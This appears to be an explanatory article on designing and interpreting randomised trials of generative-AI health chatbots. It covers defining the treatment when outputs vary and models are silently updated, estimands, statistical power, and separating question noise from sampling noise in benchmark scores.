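# Efficacy evidence for AI systems whose outputs vary and whose models change

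## How a trial shows that a treatment works, and what generative systems change

Efficacy is a treatment's effect on an outcome people care about, measured under the conditions of a trial. In medicine the standard evidence for it is the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to receive either the treatment or something else, then compare what happens to the two groups. Researchers developed the method largely for drugs, later used it for devices and software, and now apply it to products built on generative AI, software that composes text, images or speech in reply to a request. The method fits these products awkwardly because, unlike tablets of a given drug, they are not the same for every patient. A chatbot can answer one question in two different ways, can respond differently when a patient rewords it, and may run on another model next month because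 the supplier has replaced the old one.

Suppose a health service is considering offering the public a chatbot that advises people on whether to seek care. A person types in some symptoms, reads the reply and decides whether to stay at home, see a family doctor or call an ambulance. The health service wants to know whether the chatbot works, meaning whether people who have it choose the right level of care more often than they would without it.

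### Randomisation and the control group

Nobody can observe what people who used the chatbot would have done without it. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, describe each person as having at least two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, of which researchers see only one. Comparing people who opted to use the chatbot with people who did not would be a poor substitute, because the users may be younger, better educated or less ill, and any of these could affect how well they choose. A confounder is a characteristic that influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Statisticians can adjust only for the confounders they have measured.

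Random assignment avoids this problem because a coin toss does not depend on age, education or illness. The two groups then differ systematically only in the treatment, and not in any other characteristic, known or unknown. Bashir and colleagues stress that this is true "on average". In any particular trial, especially a small one, one group may still end up with more of the sicker people by chance. To preserve the benefit of random assignment, analysts usually compare the groups as randomised, so someone who was offered the chatbot and never opened it still counts in the chatbot group. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of offering the chatbot, and whether to offer it is the decision the health service has to make.

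The control group is the side of the comparison that does not get the new treatment. According to *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), international guidance published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the major purpose of a control group is to separate the effects of the treatment from the effects of other factors, such as the natural course of a disease or the expectations of patients and observers. Most trials need a concurrent control, a group from the same population that researchers follow over the same period as the treated group. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* also accepts usual care as the comparison, so controls can still receive help. The trial then tests whether the new treatment works better than the current one. For the chatbot, usual care is probably a search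 engine and common sense.

Researchers also blind a trial where they can, keeping participants and staff unaware of who gets which treatment so that their expectations don't affect the results. A chatbot trial can be only partly blinded, because people can tell whether they are talking to a chatbot.

Researchers must also decide beforehand what to measure. E9, FDA's companion guidance on statistics, calls for a primary variable, generally just one, defined precisely in the trial's written plan. Changing it after seeing the results is almost never acceptable under E9, because researchers who measure twenty things will usually find at least one that appears to show an effect by chance. In the chatbot trial, the primary variable could be the share of people who choose the level of care that a panel of doctors judged right.

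### Standard error and power

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a real trial of this kind. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind most chatbots.) The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them written medical scenarios, each with five possible courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Three groups could each consult a different chatbot, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 answers. Overall, about 43% of the answers named the right course of action.

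How far might such a figure be from the truth through luck alone? The standard error measures this: it is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value if researchers repeated the trial many times with new participants. For a proportion p from n independent answers it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.43 and n = 600 that comes to 0.020, or two percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors either way, so a group that scored 43% could plausibly have a true rate between 39% and 47%. The difference between two such groups carries the luck of both, and its standard error is larger, at 2.9 points. (Most participants gave two answers, which are not quite independent, so these figures are slightly too small.)

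Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Under the same assumptions, two groups of 600 have about 80% power to detect an improvement from 43% to 51%. If the chatbot improved choices by four percentage points, a trial of this size would miss the improvement about seven times in ten. Bean and colleagues found no significant difference in the choice of care between any chatbot group and the controls. Given these power calculations, their result is good evidence against a large benefit from those chatbots but weak evidence against a small one.

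Researchers usually run the calculation in the other direction, to find how many people they need. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They wanted to show that its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, was above 75%, and they planned for a true value of 85%. They allowed a 2.5% chance of a false positive result and wanted at least 85% power. The standard formula is

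n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.04 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is 0.75, p₁ is 0.85, and 1.96 and 1.04 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 2.5% and the 85%. It gives 149, the number of patients with the disease that the team's plan required. The gap between p₀ and p₁ is squared in the denominator, so halving the effect one hopes to detect roughly quadruples the trial.

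### Efficacy, effectiveness and accuracy

Accuracy on a test is how often a system's output matches a reference answer. A system can be highly accurate without helping anyone. Efficacy is the treatment's effect on the people who receive it, compared with a control group. Effectiveness is the treatment's effect in ordinary use, where nobody is following a study plan.

The study by Bean and colleagues shows that an accurate model can fail to help the people who use it. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, the models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used those same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions. Users left out symptoms, and when a chatbot did mention a relevant condition,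 they often left it out of their final answer.

A system's measured accuracy depends on where it is tested. Abràmoff and colleagues found a sensitivity of 87.2% in primary care clinics, while an almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. They attributed the drop to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours' training, and a less selected set of patients. The clinic study measured only accuracy; it had no control group and did not test whether patients received better care. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a later randomised trial that tested this with the same product and found that screening and follow-up increased.

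The step from efficacy to effectiveness is harder to measure. E9 acknowledges that no single trial can fully represent future users, because place, time and local medical practice all affect its results. Participants in the chatbot study were paid to imagine symptoms, and a frightened person with a real headache may behave differently. During a technical fault in the study, two of the models timed out, and the researchers replaced the 98 people affected. This was reasonable for testing what a working chatbot can achieve, but in ordinary use patients sometimes get no answer.

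### Why trials assume a fixed treatment

All of this reasoning assumes that "the treatment" is one thing. Drug manufacturers ensure this by making each tablet to a specification, and regulators take even small departures seriously. E9, for example, describes researchers who want to disguise two drugs by putting them in matching capsules. The new formulation might change how the body handles the drug, so they may first have to show that the old and new forms are bioequivalent, roughly that they deliver the drug to the body in the same way.

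Conventional medical software meets the assumption by being locked. FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Adaptive algorithms, by contrast, keep learning after release. FDA noted that the AI devices it had allowed onto the market by then were typically locked.

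The retinopathy trial was unusually strict about locking its software. An outside firm locked it before the study began, kept the results in escrow and barred the manufacturer from access until the data were final. The inputs were also nearly fixed. Trained operators took two specified photographs of each eye with one model of camera, and a second algorithm prompted them to retake photographs when the quality was too low. The manufacturer later paired a modified version of the software with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye. A separate preregistered study, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested that combination.

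Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) write in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* that developers of medical AI usually train a model, freeze it, deploy it and seldom change it afterwards. They consider this approach a poor fit for language models. Adam Mahdi, a senior author on the chatbot study, said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2026) that AI systems need rigorous testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. The case for a control group applies to AI systems as it does to medicines. But a medicine stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy, whereas a language model product does not, because of how language models generate text.

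### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, gives the example of "encoded", which might split into "en", "code" and "d". The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Dobriban defines a generative model as a way of sampling an output Y from a probability distribution p(· | x), where x is the input. The user therefore sees one draw from the distribution of possible replies to an input.

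A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Say the chatbot has written "You should see a doctor" and the candidates for the next token are "today" at 60%, "soon" at 30% and "if", as in "if it gets worse", at 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 brings them closer together, at roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which in principle makes the output repeatable. If that token gives the wrong advice, everyone who types the same message gets that advice.

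The input x contains more than the patient's latest message. It normally begins with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might tell the chatbot to be cautious about chest pain. The conversation so far comes next, including the chatbot's replies, so a chance difference in the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. Many products also add documents that the software has looked up. The patient therefore uses a configured system, which consists of the model and its system prompt, settings, sources, tools and interface.

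Researchers can access a model through a consumer app or a programming interface (API). In an app, the supplier chooses the system prompt and settings, and often does not disclose them. An API lets researchers send text to the model from their own software and control more of the configuration. Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ through APIs with their own chat window, a setup that may differ from the apps the public uses. With either method, outsiders can see only the inputs and outputs of most of the strongest commercial models.

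### Three departures from a fixed treatment

Sampling variance is the variation between outputs when the same configured system gets the same input again. If a hundred patients send the advice chatbot the same message at a temperature of 1, the probabilities above imply that about sixty will be told to see a doctor today, thirty to see one soon, and ten to wait and see. Older chatbots that followed a decision tree gave the same reply to the same message. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, warn that researchers used to consistent systems may mistake a chance output for a flaw in the interface design. In a trial, a patient's outcome now depends on which reply the system happened to generate as well as on the patient. It is therefore not obvious whether the treatment is the reply a patient received or the distribution it came from, or whether the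 usual standard error covers this extra source of chance.

Prompt sensitivity is variation in the output when the wording or format of the input changes but its meaning does not. The retinopathy software had trained operators and a quality check between the patient and the algorithm, whereas the advice chatbot receives whatever the patient types. Bean and colleagues report two participants who described the same emergency, bleeding around the brain, in very similar messages to GPT-4o. The model advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. The messages differed in meaning as well as wording, because only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is medically important. Sampling could also account for some or all of the difference in advice, since each message went to the model once. Participants in a trial of such a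 chatbot supply part of the treatment themselves, so it is unclear how far the result holds for people who describe their symptoms differently.

A silent update is a change to the model, or to how the supplier serves it, that users are not told about. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks of 2024 and published in 2026, and a trial that followed patients' health would take longer. If the supplier of the advice chatbot replaces the model halfway through a trial, participants who joined early and late receive different treatments under one name, and the researchers may not know it. Announced changes raise much the same problem after the trial. Rosenthal and colleagues list moving to a new model version, switching vendors, rewriting the system prompt and altering the interface among the ways a deployed system can change. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher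 on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether their users will do any better. A health service that buys the chatbot after reading a favourable trial will get the version on sale that day, and needs to know whether the result still applies.

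## What counts as the treatment when every recipient gets a different output

Suppose a trial finds that the advice chatbot raised the share of people choosing the right level of care by five percentage points. Whether that finding applies to the version now on sale depends on what "the advice chatbot" means. It could mean the replies participants read, the model that wrote them, the whole product as the researchers set it up, or the product's general approach. Each definition supports a different claim, and the statistical methods used in trials apply only once someone has chosen a definition.

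### The assumption of no hidden versions

Statisticians write the two potential outcomes for person i as Yᵢ(1) with the chatbot and Yᵢ(0) with usual care. Here, Y is 1 if the person chooses the right level of care and 0 if not. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect on that person as a comparison of the two outcomes, such as Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). A trial estimates the average effect over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means "the average of".

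This notation allows only one value of Yᵢ(1). The statistician Donald Rubin named the condition behind it the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) divides the assumption into two parts. One person's outcome must not depend on which treatment other people receive, and the treatment must not come in several versions that would give the same person different outcomes. If both hold, the outcome that researchers observe in someone who received treatment a is Yᵢ(a), a property known as consistency. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that if there are hidden versions, a person has more than one potential outcome under what the researchers call a single treatment. Randomisation does not solve this problem, because it makes the two groups comparable but does not make the treatment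 uniform.

Few treatments satisfy the assumption perfectly. Even aspirin tablets may differ slightly in their active ingredient. The tutorial *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop early or continue for months, who feed exclusively or supplement, and who use the breast or a bottle. According to the tutorial, such variation can affect how well a result carries over to new settings, in ways that are hard to predict.

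A chatbot violates the assumption much more than aspirin does. In the earlier example, the patient's message has a 60% chance of producing "see a doctor today". Suppose she needs to see a doctor today and will go only if the chatbot tells her to. Her outcome with the chatbot is then 1 on some runs and 0 on others, so Yᵢ(1) has no single value.

### What a trial estimates when versions differ

VanderWeele and Hernan account for versions by adding a second term to the notation, so that Yᵢ(a, k) is the outcome person i would have under version k of treatment a. Their main example is surgery by one of three surgeons, which gives each patient three potential outcomes under surgery: Yᵢ(1, 1), Yᵢ(1, 2) and Yᵢ(1, 3). If the three are equal for every patient, the version makes no difference to the outcome, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. This condition can hold for one outcome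 and fail for another, since two surgeons might have identical survival rates but leave very different scars.

Now let Kᵢ(a) be the version that person i would receive if assigned to treatment a. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that the ordinary comparison between the arms of a randomised trial estimates

E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))]

In words, this is the average outcome if everyone were assigned to the treatment and received whichever version the trial's arrangements would have given them, minus the same average for the control condition. Researchers can validly estimate this effect for the mixture of versions without knowing who received which version, or even that there were different versions.

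Suppose the supplier of the advice chatbot replaces the model partway through a trial. Version A adds 8 percentage points to the share of people who choose correctly and reaches 60% of the treatment arm. Version B adds 2 points and reaches the other 40%. The trial reports

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 points

The published effect of 5.6 points is an average over A and B, and no participant used a system with that effect. A clinic that signs up after the trial will receive only B and should expect 2 points. The average would also be 5.6 if A added 12 points and B took away 4, and the clinic would then be buying a harmful product based on a favourable trial.

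To account for this gap, *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes subtracting a bias term, K, from the study's estimated effect to get the effect of the intervention one has in mind. For the clinic that will receive B, K is 5.6 − 2 = 3.6. The clinic cannot calculate K from the trial's overall result, so it has to propose a range based on what it knows about the versions. If it believes only that B is between useless and as good as A, K lies between 0 and 5.6, and B's effect could be anything from zero to the full published figure.

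The weights of 60% and 40% are enough in this example because the date of the switch decided who got which version. When the version depends on the person, the trial averages each version's effect among the people who received it. If one surgeon takes the hardest cases, the average includes that surgeon's effect on hard cases only. Likewise, people who describe their symptoms clearly may get better replies from a chatbot. A clinic whose patients write differently would then get a different mix of replies from the same product.

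Control conditions can also have more than one version. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. In liver transplantation, donated livers vary in quality, but *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* notes that going without a transplant has only one version. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that "treatment is better than control" always refers to the way a study happened to distribute the versions of both. Even when a study finds the treatment better, some version of the control could be better than every version of the treatment if few people in the control group received it.

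### Older treatments that vary by design

Researchers have run trials of variable treatments for decades, and surgery gives the clearest argument for accepting an average. A health system comparing surgery with radiation for cancer cannot have its best surgeon perform every operation, so it needs to know how patients fare on average across the surgeons it has. According to VanderWeele and Hernan's result, a trial provides that average. The same argument applies well to sampling variance, since a clinic using a chatbot at temperature 1 cannot guarantee every patient the best of its possible replies. There is much less reason to settle for an average over model versions, because a supplier can serve one snapshot to every patient at once, which no surgeon can do.

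Psychotherapy researchers tried to reduce variation by writing treatment manuals, training and supervising therapists, and monitoring whether they followed the manual, as *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) recounts. A large literature on efficacy relies on these methods. But Mohr and colleagues doubt that a manual standardizes a therapy as well as a factory standardizes a drug, and they note that therapists in ordinary practice rarely deliver a therapy as it was delivered in the trial.

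Community health programmes vary even more. The UK's Medical Research Council advised researchers to standardise the content of such programmes across the sites of a trial. Some health promotion specialists agreed that trials required standard content, and rejected trials because programmes have to adapt to local conditions such as literacy. Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004), in *Complex interventions*, proposed standardising the function of each component and letting its form vary. The function of a workshop for family doctors, for instance, may be to involve them in changing how their organisation works. A site that achieves this in another format still delivers the same intervention. In its later guidance, *Developing and evaluating complex interventions*, the Council accepts that tailored programmes may work better than fully standardised ones, and asks researchers to describe in detail what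 each trial delivered.

### Four definitions of the treatment

The narrowest definition makes each output its own treatment. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) uses this definition, which restores a well-defined outcome, Yᵢ(o), for each person i and reply o. But most replies occur only once, so there is no group of people who received the same treatment and whose outcomes could be averaged.

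Athey and colleagues therefore study features that many replies share. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people follow advice more often when it includes a deadline, such as "within four hours". In the simplest version of the method, the software writes two replies to a patient's message, shows one at random and records whether each contained a deadline. Each random choice is an experiment on one person, and the developer can average the results over thousands of them. The method estimates the effect of replies with deadlines as this chatbot writes them, including the effect of anything else that tends to accompany a deadline, such as a firmer tone. The estimate could help the developer improve the product, but it cannot show whether a health service should offer the chatbot, because the experiments compare the chatbot's replies with each other rather than with usual care.

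A broader definition equates the treatment with one snapshot of the model, which is more exact than a model's name. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agree that labels such as "GPT-4" may cover snapshots that behave differently. They say that readers should take the pooled estimates in their review of language models in mental health care as averages over several closely related models. But patients never use a snapshot on its own. The same snapshot may send more people to hospital if the system prompt tells it to be cautious about chest pain.

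The configured system is a definition that covers everything that shapes the reply. It treats the product as a rule that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), a paper on replacing or supplementing human responses in experiments with generated ones, provides a way to write this down. The output is a random variable, and its distribution depends on the model, the prompt, the settings for sampling and the inputs. For the advice chatbot one would add the retrieval sources and tools. If s stands for the whole configuration and pₛ(o | xᵢ) for the probability of reply o to person i's message xᵢ, that person's expected outcome is

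rᵢ(s) = Σₒ pₛ(o | xᵢ) Yᵢ(o)

The formula multiplies the outcome under each possible reply by the probability of that reply and adds up the results. For the patient who goes to the doctor only if told to go today, rᵢ(s) is 0.60 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises it to 0.78, which makes the change of setting a change of treatment. (In a longer conversation, o is the whole exchange, which also depends on how the person responds.)

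Each person now has a single well-defined quantity under treatment, even though the replies vary. Knaeble and colleagues define consistency for this situation as the requirement that a person's outcome have the same probability distribution whether the treatment comes about naturally or someone sets it. The definition also answers an objection in *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), which shows that the effect of a treatment with several components is undefined until someone specifies how the intervention distributes them. Athey and colleagues point out that a deployed algorithm supplies such a distribution by generating content.

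The treatment can be defined most broadly as a principle that many different systems could carry out. Mohr and colleagues proposed this definition for apps and websites that help people change their behaviour. They argued that keeping an app unchanged during a long trial also preserves its faults, and may produce evidence about an outdated product. If the developers improve the app during the trial and report the changes, readers will ask what the trial tested. Mohr and colleagues answer that it tested a principle, which the investigators must define before the trial by writing down which strategies the app supports, through which features, and for what purpose.

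Mohr and colleagues illustrate this with MyFitnessPal, a diet and exercise app. Its principle might have been that goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback, delivered through logging and data displays, help people lose weight and become more active. Adding a barcode scanner makes logging easier but doesn't change the principle. Adding a social network probably would change it, because users may then lose weight to keep up with their friends or because other users give them advice. Mohr and colleagues also ask investigators to compare each proposed version with the first as well as the previous one, since several minor changes can add up to a different treatment.

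For the advice chatbot, a principle might be that asking about warning signs one at a time and then recommending a single level of care helps people choose correctly. The four definitions classify common changes to the product as follows.

| Definition of the treatment | New system prompt | New model | New retrieval source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | Same kinds of reply, in new proportions | Same kinds of reply, in new proportions | Some replies may contain new facts |
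| One snapshot | Same treatment | New treatment | Same treatment |
| Configured system | New treatment | New treatment | New treatment |
| Principle | Same, unless the prompt adds or drops a strategy | Same, if the new model still follows the principle | Same, unless the source adds a new function |

Under a literal reading of the configured-system definition, correcting a typing error in the system prompt creates a new treatment. Under treatment variation irrelevance, the two configurations can count as one treatment for a given outcome if the correction changes that outcome for nobody. Similar-looking replies do not prove this, because the condition is about patients. It also has to hold separately for each outcome, since a prompt that shortens the replies could leave people's choice of care unchanged and make them more anxious.

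The principle definition is harder to apply when the supplier replaces the model, because a language model instructed to ask about warning signs may skip some of them or add reassurance that nobody planned. Mohr and colleagues' apps mostly did not have this problem, since a screen programmed to ask for a user's weight will do so. Researchers therefore have to check transcripts to see whether the new model carries out the principle, much as psychotherapy researchers check recordings against a manual.

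If the chatbot retrieves information from a live website, its output distribution can change every day without any action by the developer. Researchers can freeze a copy of the source for the trial, or they can define the treatment as a system that consults the current national guidelines. With the second option, the result applies to future guidelines only if people assume those guidelines will be about as good as the present ones. Adding live appointment times to the source would be a bigger change, since easier booking alone might lead people to seek care more often.

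### Can a trial test a principle?

The obvious objection to a broad definition is that no result could count against it. If the chatbot trial fails, supporters of the principle can say the model was too weak to carry it out, and if the trial succeeds, any company can claim its own product follows the same principle.

In an illustrative equation, Mohr and colleagues model the benefit of an app as β, the effect of the best possible version on someone who uses it fully, multiplied by one fraction for the shortcomings of the actual version and another for incomplete use. Even if everyone uses the app fully, the equation predicts the same 5-point benefit whether β is 10 points and the app achieves half of it or β is 5 points and the app achieves all of it. Researchers therefore cannot estimate β without a further assumption, such as that one of the versions they tried was the best possible.

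Writing the principle down before the trial, with a list of what may change, answers part of the objection because it prevents investigators from redefining the treatment once they have seen the results. The written principle also gives buyers a specification. Mohr and colleagues suggest that buyers could use it to tell when a product no longer matches the one they bought.

Investigators must also show that each version delivered the principle. Hawe and colleagues made this a condition of their proposal and warned against using talk of complex systems as an excuse for "anything goes". Keep Well, a health improvement programme with several pilot sites, did not meet the condition. Both its form and its function varied between sites and over time, according to *Do health improvement programmes fit with MRC guidance on evaluating complex interventions?*, so Hawe and colleagues' defence of controlled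 trials did not cover the programme.

Mohr and colleagues note that the most direct test is to withhold the principle from some participants. For the chatbot, researchers could run two versions on the same model snapshot, one that asks about warning signs in order and one that answers freely. If both groups chose equally well, that would be evidence against the principle. Blaming the result on a weak model would mean conceding that the principle does not help with models of that strength.

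These replies make a principle testable, but one trial is still not enough. A trial of one chatbot with 1,200 patients includes only one system that carries out the principle, so it can't show how much the effect varies between such systems. Estimating that variation would take trials of several systems, or assumptions about what they have in common. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about a specific configuration and not about AI in general.

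For most trials, the configured system is therefore the best definition of the treatment for the main claim, because it is the narrowest definition that still describes what a health service can decide to offer. Investigators who also want to make a claim about a principle can state it separately and say how many systems they tested it on.

### Writing the choice into the estimand

Drug regulators already expect sponsors to state precisely what effect a trial is meant to estimate. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an addendum to the E9 guidance, calls this the estimand and asks sponsors to define it before they design the trial. They must specify the treatment and its alternative, the population, the outcome variable and the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in percentages. They must also say how they will handle intercurrent events, which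 occur after treatment begins and affect what the outcome measurements mean or whether they exist. Examples include a patient stopping a drug or taking an additional one.

The addendum is about medicines, but its approach to background therapy applies directly to software. If researchers define the treatment as "drug A added to drug B, dosed as required", a change in the dose of B is part of the treatment, but if they define it as "drug A", the same change is an intercurrent event and they need a plan for handling it. Similarly, a new model is part of the treatment if they define it as "the advice chatbot, with whatever updates the supplier releases", but an intercurrent event if they define it as "the advice chatbot running on this snapshot".

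FDA describes several strategies for handling intercurrent events, and they give different results in the example with versions A and B. A treatment policy strategy uses everyone's outcome whether or not the event occurred. It gives 5.6 points, the effect of offering the chatbot as the supplier ran it during the trial. A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened in a stated scenario. The effect is 8 points if the supplier had kept A throughout, and 2 points if B had been in place from the start, which is the estimate needed by the clinic that will receive B. All three numbers are correct for the effects they describe, but the two hypothetical estimates require the researchers to know when the switch took place and to assume that people who joined before and after it would have responded alike.

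Technical failures require the same kind of decision. When two models timed out in their study, Bean and colleagues replaced the affected participants. This in effect estimates what the chatbots would achieve if they always answered. A composite strategy, which makes the event part of the outcome, would instead count each person who got no reply as someone the chatbot had failed to help. A health service worried about outages might prefer that estimate.

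In *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2025) apply the addendum to online mental health programs. They consider it a mistake to equate the treatment with the program, which is usually only the main part of a regimen that may also include reminders, human guidance, emergency procedures and permission to take antidepressants. They want protocols to describe the whole regimen and define what "being treated" means, since getting access to a program is a different treatment from completing its modules.

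Their example of two imaginary trials shows what happens when researchers don't state the estimand. Both trials compare the same depression program with a waiting list. One records symptoms only while people are using the program and fills in the missing values statistically, so it estimates what the effect would be if nobody dropped out. The other follows everyone, including people who stop using the program, so its estimate reflects the dropout that occurs. Readers can discover this difference only by working backwards from the methods, and they may get it wrong, as *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* points out. They will often have to do this, because the group that updated the main reporting guideline for trials did not reach consensus on including estimands, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*.

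For the advice chatbot, the protocol might define the treatment as access to the chatbot for one conversation, compared with whatever people normally use. The chatbot would run on a named snapshot with a numbered system prompt, a temperature of 1 and a copy of the national guidelines from a stated date. The protocol would add that spelling corrections do not create a new treatment, that a conversation with no reply counts as a wrong choice, and that the main analysis excludes anyone randomised, to either group, after the supplier replaces the model. A clinic could then check this definition against the product on offer to see which parts of the product the trial had tested.

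## Variation between repeated runs of the same prompt

Even if a protocol fixes the snapshot, system prompt and temperature, the chatbot will still answer the same message differently on different runs. How much this sampling variance matters depends on what researchers want to measure. The simplest case is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule.

### Question noise and sampling noise

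Suppose developers test the advice chatbot on 200 written cases, each with one correct level of care. On each run, the chatbot has some probability pᵢ of getting case i right, perhaps 1 for an obvious case and 0.3 for a hard one. The developers want the average of pᵢ over all the cases the chatbot might be given. Their score can differ from that average because they happened to choose easy cases, which is question noise, or because the chatbot happened to answer the chosen cases well on that run, which is sampling noise.

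The law of total variance says that these two parts add up. With N questions and k runs of each, the standard error of the score is given by

SE² = Var(pᵢ)/N + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(Nk)

Var(pᵢ) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, averaged over the questions. Only the sampling term contains k, so running each question more times reduces sampling noise but not question noise.

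For a chatbot that gets about 72% of cases right, the variance between cases and the variance between runs of the same case could both be 0.10. With 200 cases run once each, the standard error would be 3.2 percentage points. Running each case ten times would reduce it to 2.3, and no number of runs could reduce it below 2.2. Using the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different cases would reduce it to 1.0.

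Evaluators can easily report that 1.0 by mistake if they treat ten answers to each of 200 cases as 2,000 independent answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this and recommends averaging the runs of each question before calculating the standard error. Related questions cause a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when Miller accounted for this grouping. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual standard errors understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, so even the figures for 200 cases may be slightly optimistic.

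### How large the two components are

Miller set out the formulas but did not measure how much sampling noise typical benchmarks contain. Wang (2025) measured this in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using millions of answers to individual questions and more than 100,000 pairs of models. For each pair, Wang subtracted one model's score from the other's on each question, then split the variance of the differences into question noise and sampling noise.

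In most of these comparisons, sampling noise accounted for most of the noise in the difference between two models' scores. Models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting their scores cancels much of the question noise. Their random draws are independent, so their sampling noise adds up. Question noise doesn't cancel in a single model's score. Wang found that a beta distribution fits the spread of question difficulties well, and under that distribution a single score has equal amounts of sampling noise and question noise, as in the example with two components of 0.10. The split also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

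Repeated runs can make much smaller differences between models detectable. If two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, their overall scores from a single run each must differ by 11 percentage points to reach statistical significance. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. On MATH500, for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from sampling noise. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 software repair tasks. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Averaging each task over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

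When each question has been run only once, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two models is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy of either model and N is the number of questions. Two chatbots that score around 72% on the 200 cases would have to differ by about 6 percentage points before anyone could be confident that one was better. Published rankings often ignore this uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

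Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models an open-ended task, listing uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each of 10 prompts 100 times per model. Differences between repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model accounted for 10.6% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 33.7% of the variance in how many there were. Most of the rest came from the choice of model and, for originality, the prompt. A trial that uses one model and one prompt removes those sources, so repeated runs would account for a larger share of the remaining variation.

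Wang acknowledges that averaging over enough runs can make even a small difference between models statistically significant, such as a 60% versus a 61% chance of answering each question correctly. Someone still has to decide whether a difference of one percentage point on written cases matters to patients.

### When every participant gets a fresh reply

Each participant in a chatbot trial normally has their own conversation, with newly generated replies. The usual standard error therefore already includes the variance from the model's random sampling of replies, so researchers don't need to adjust for it separately.

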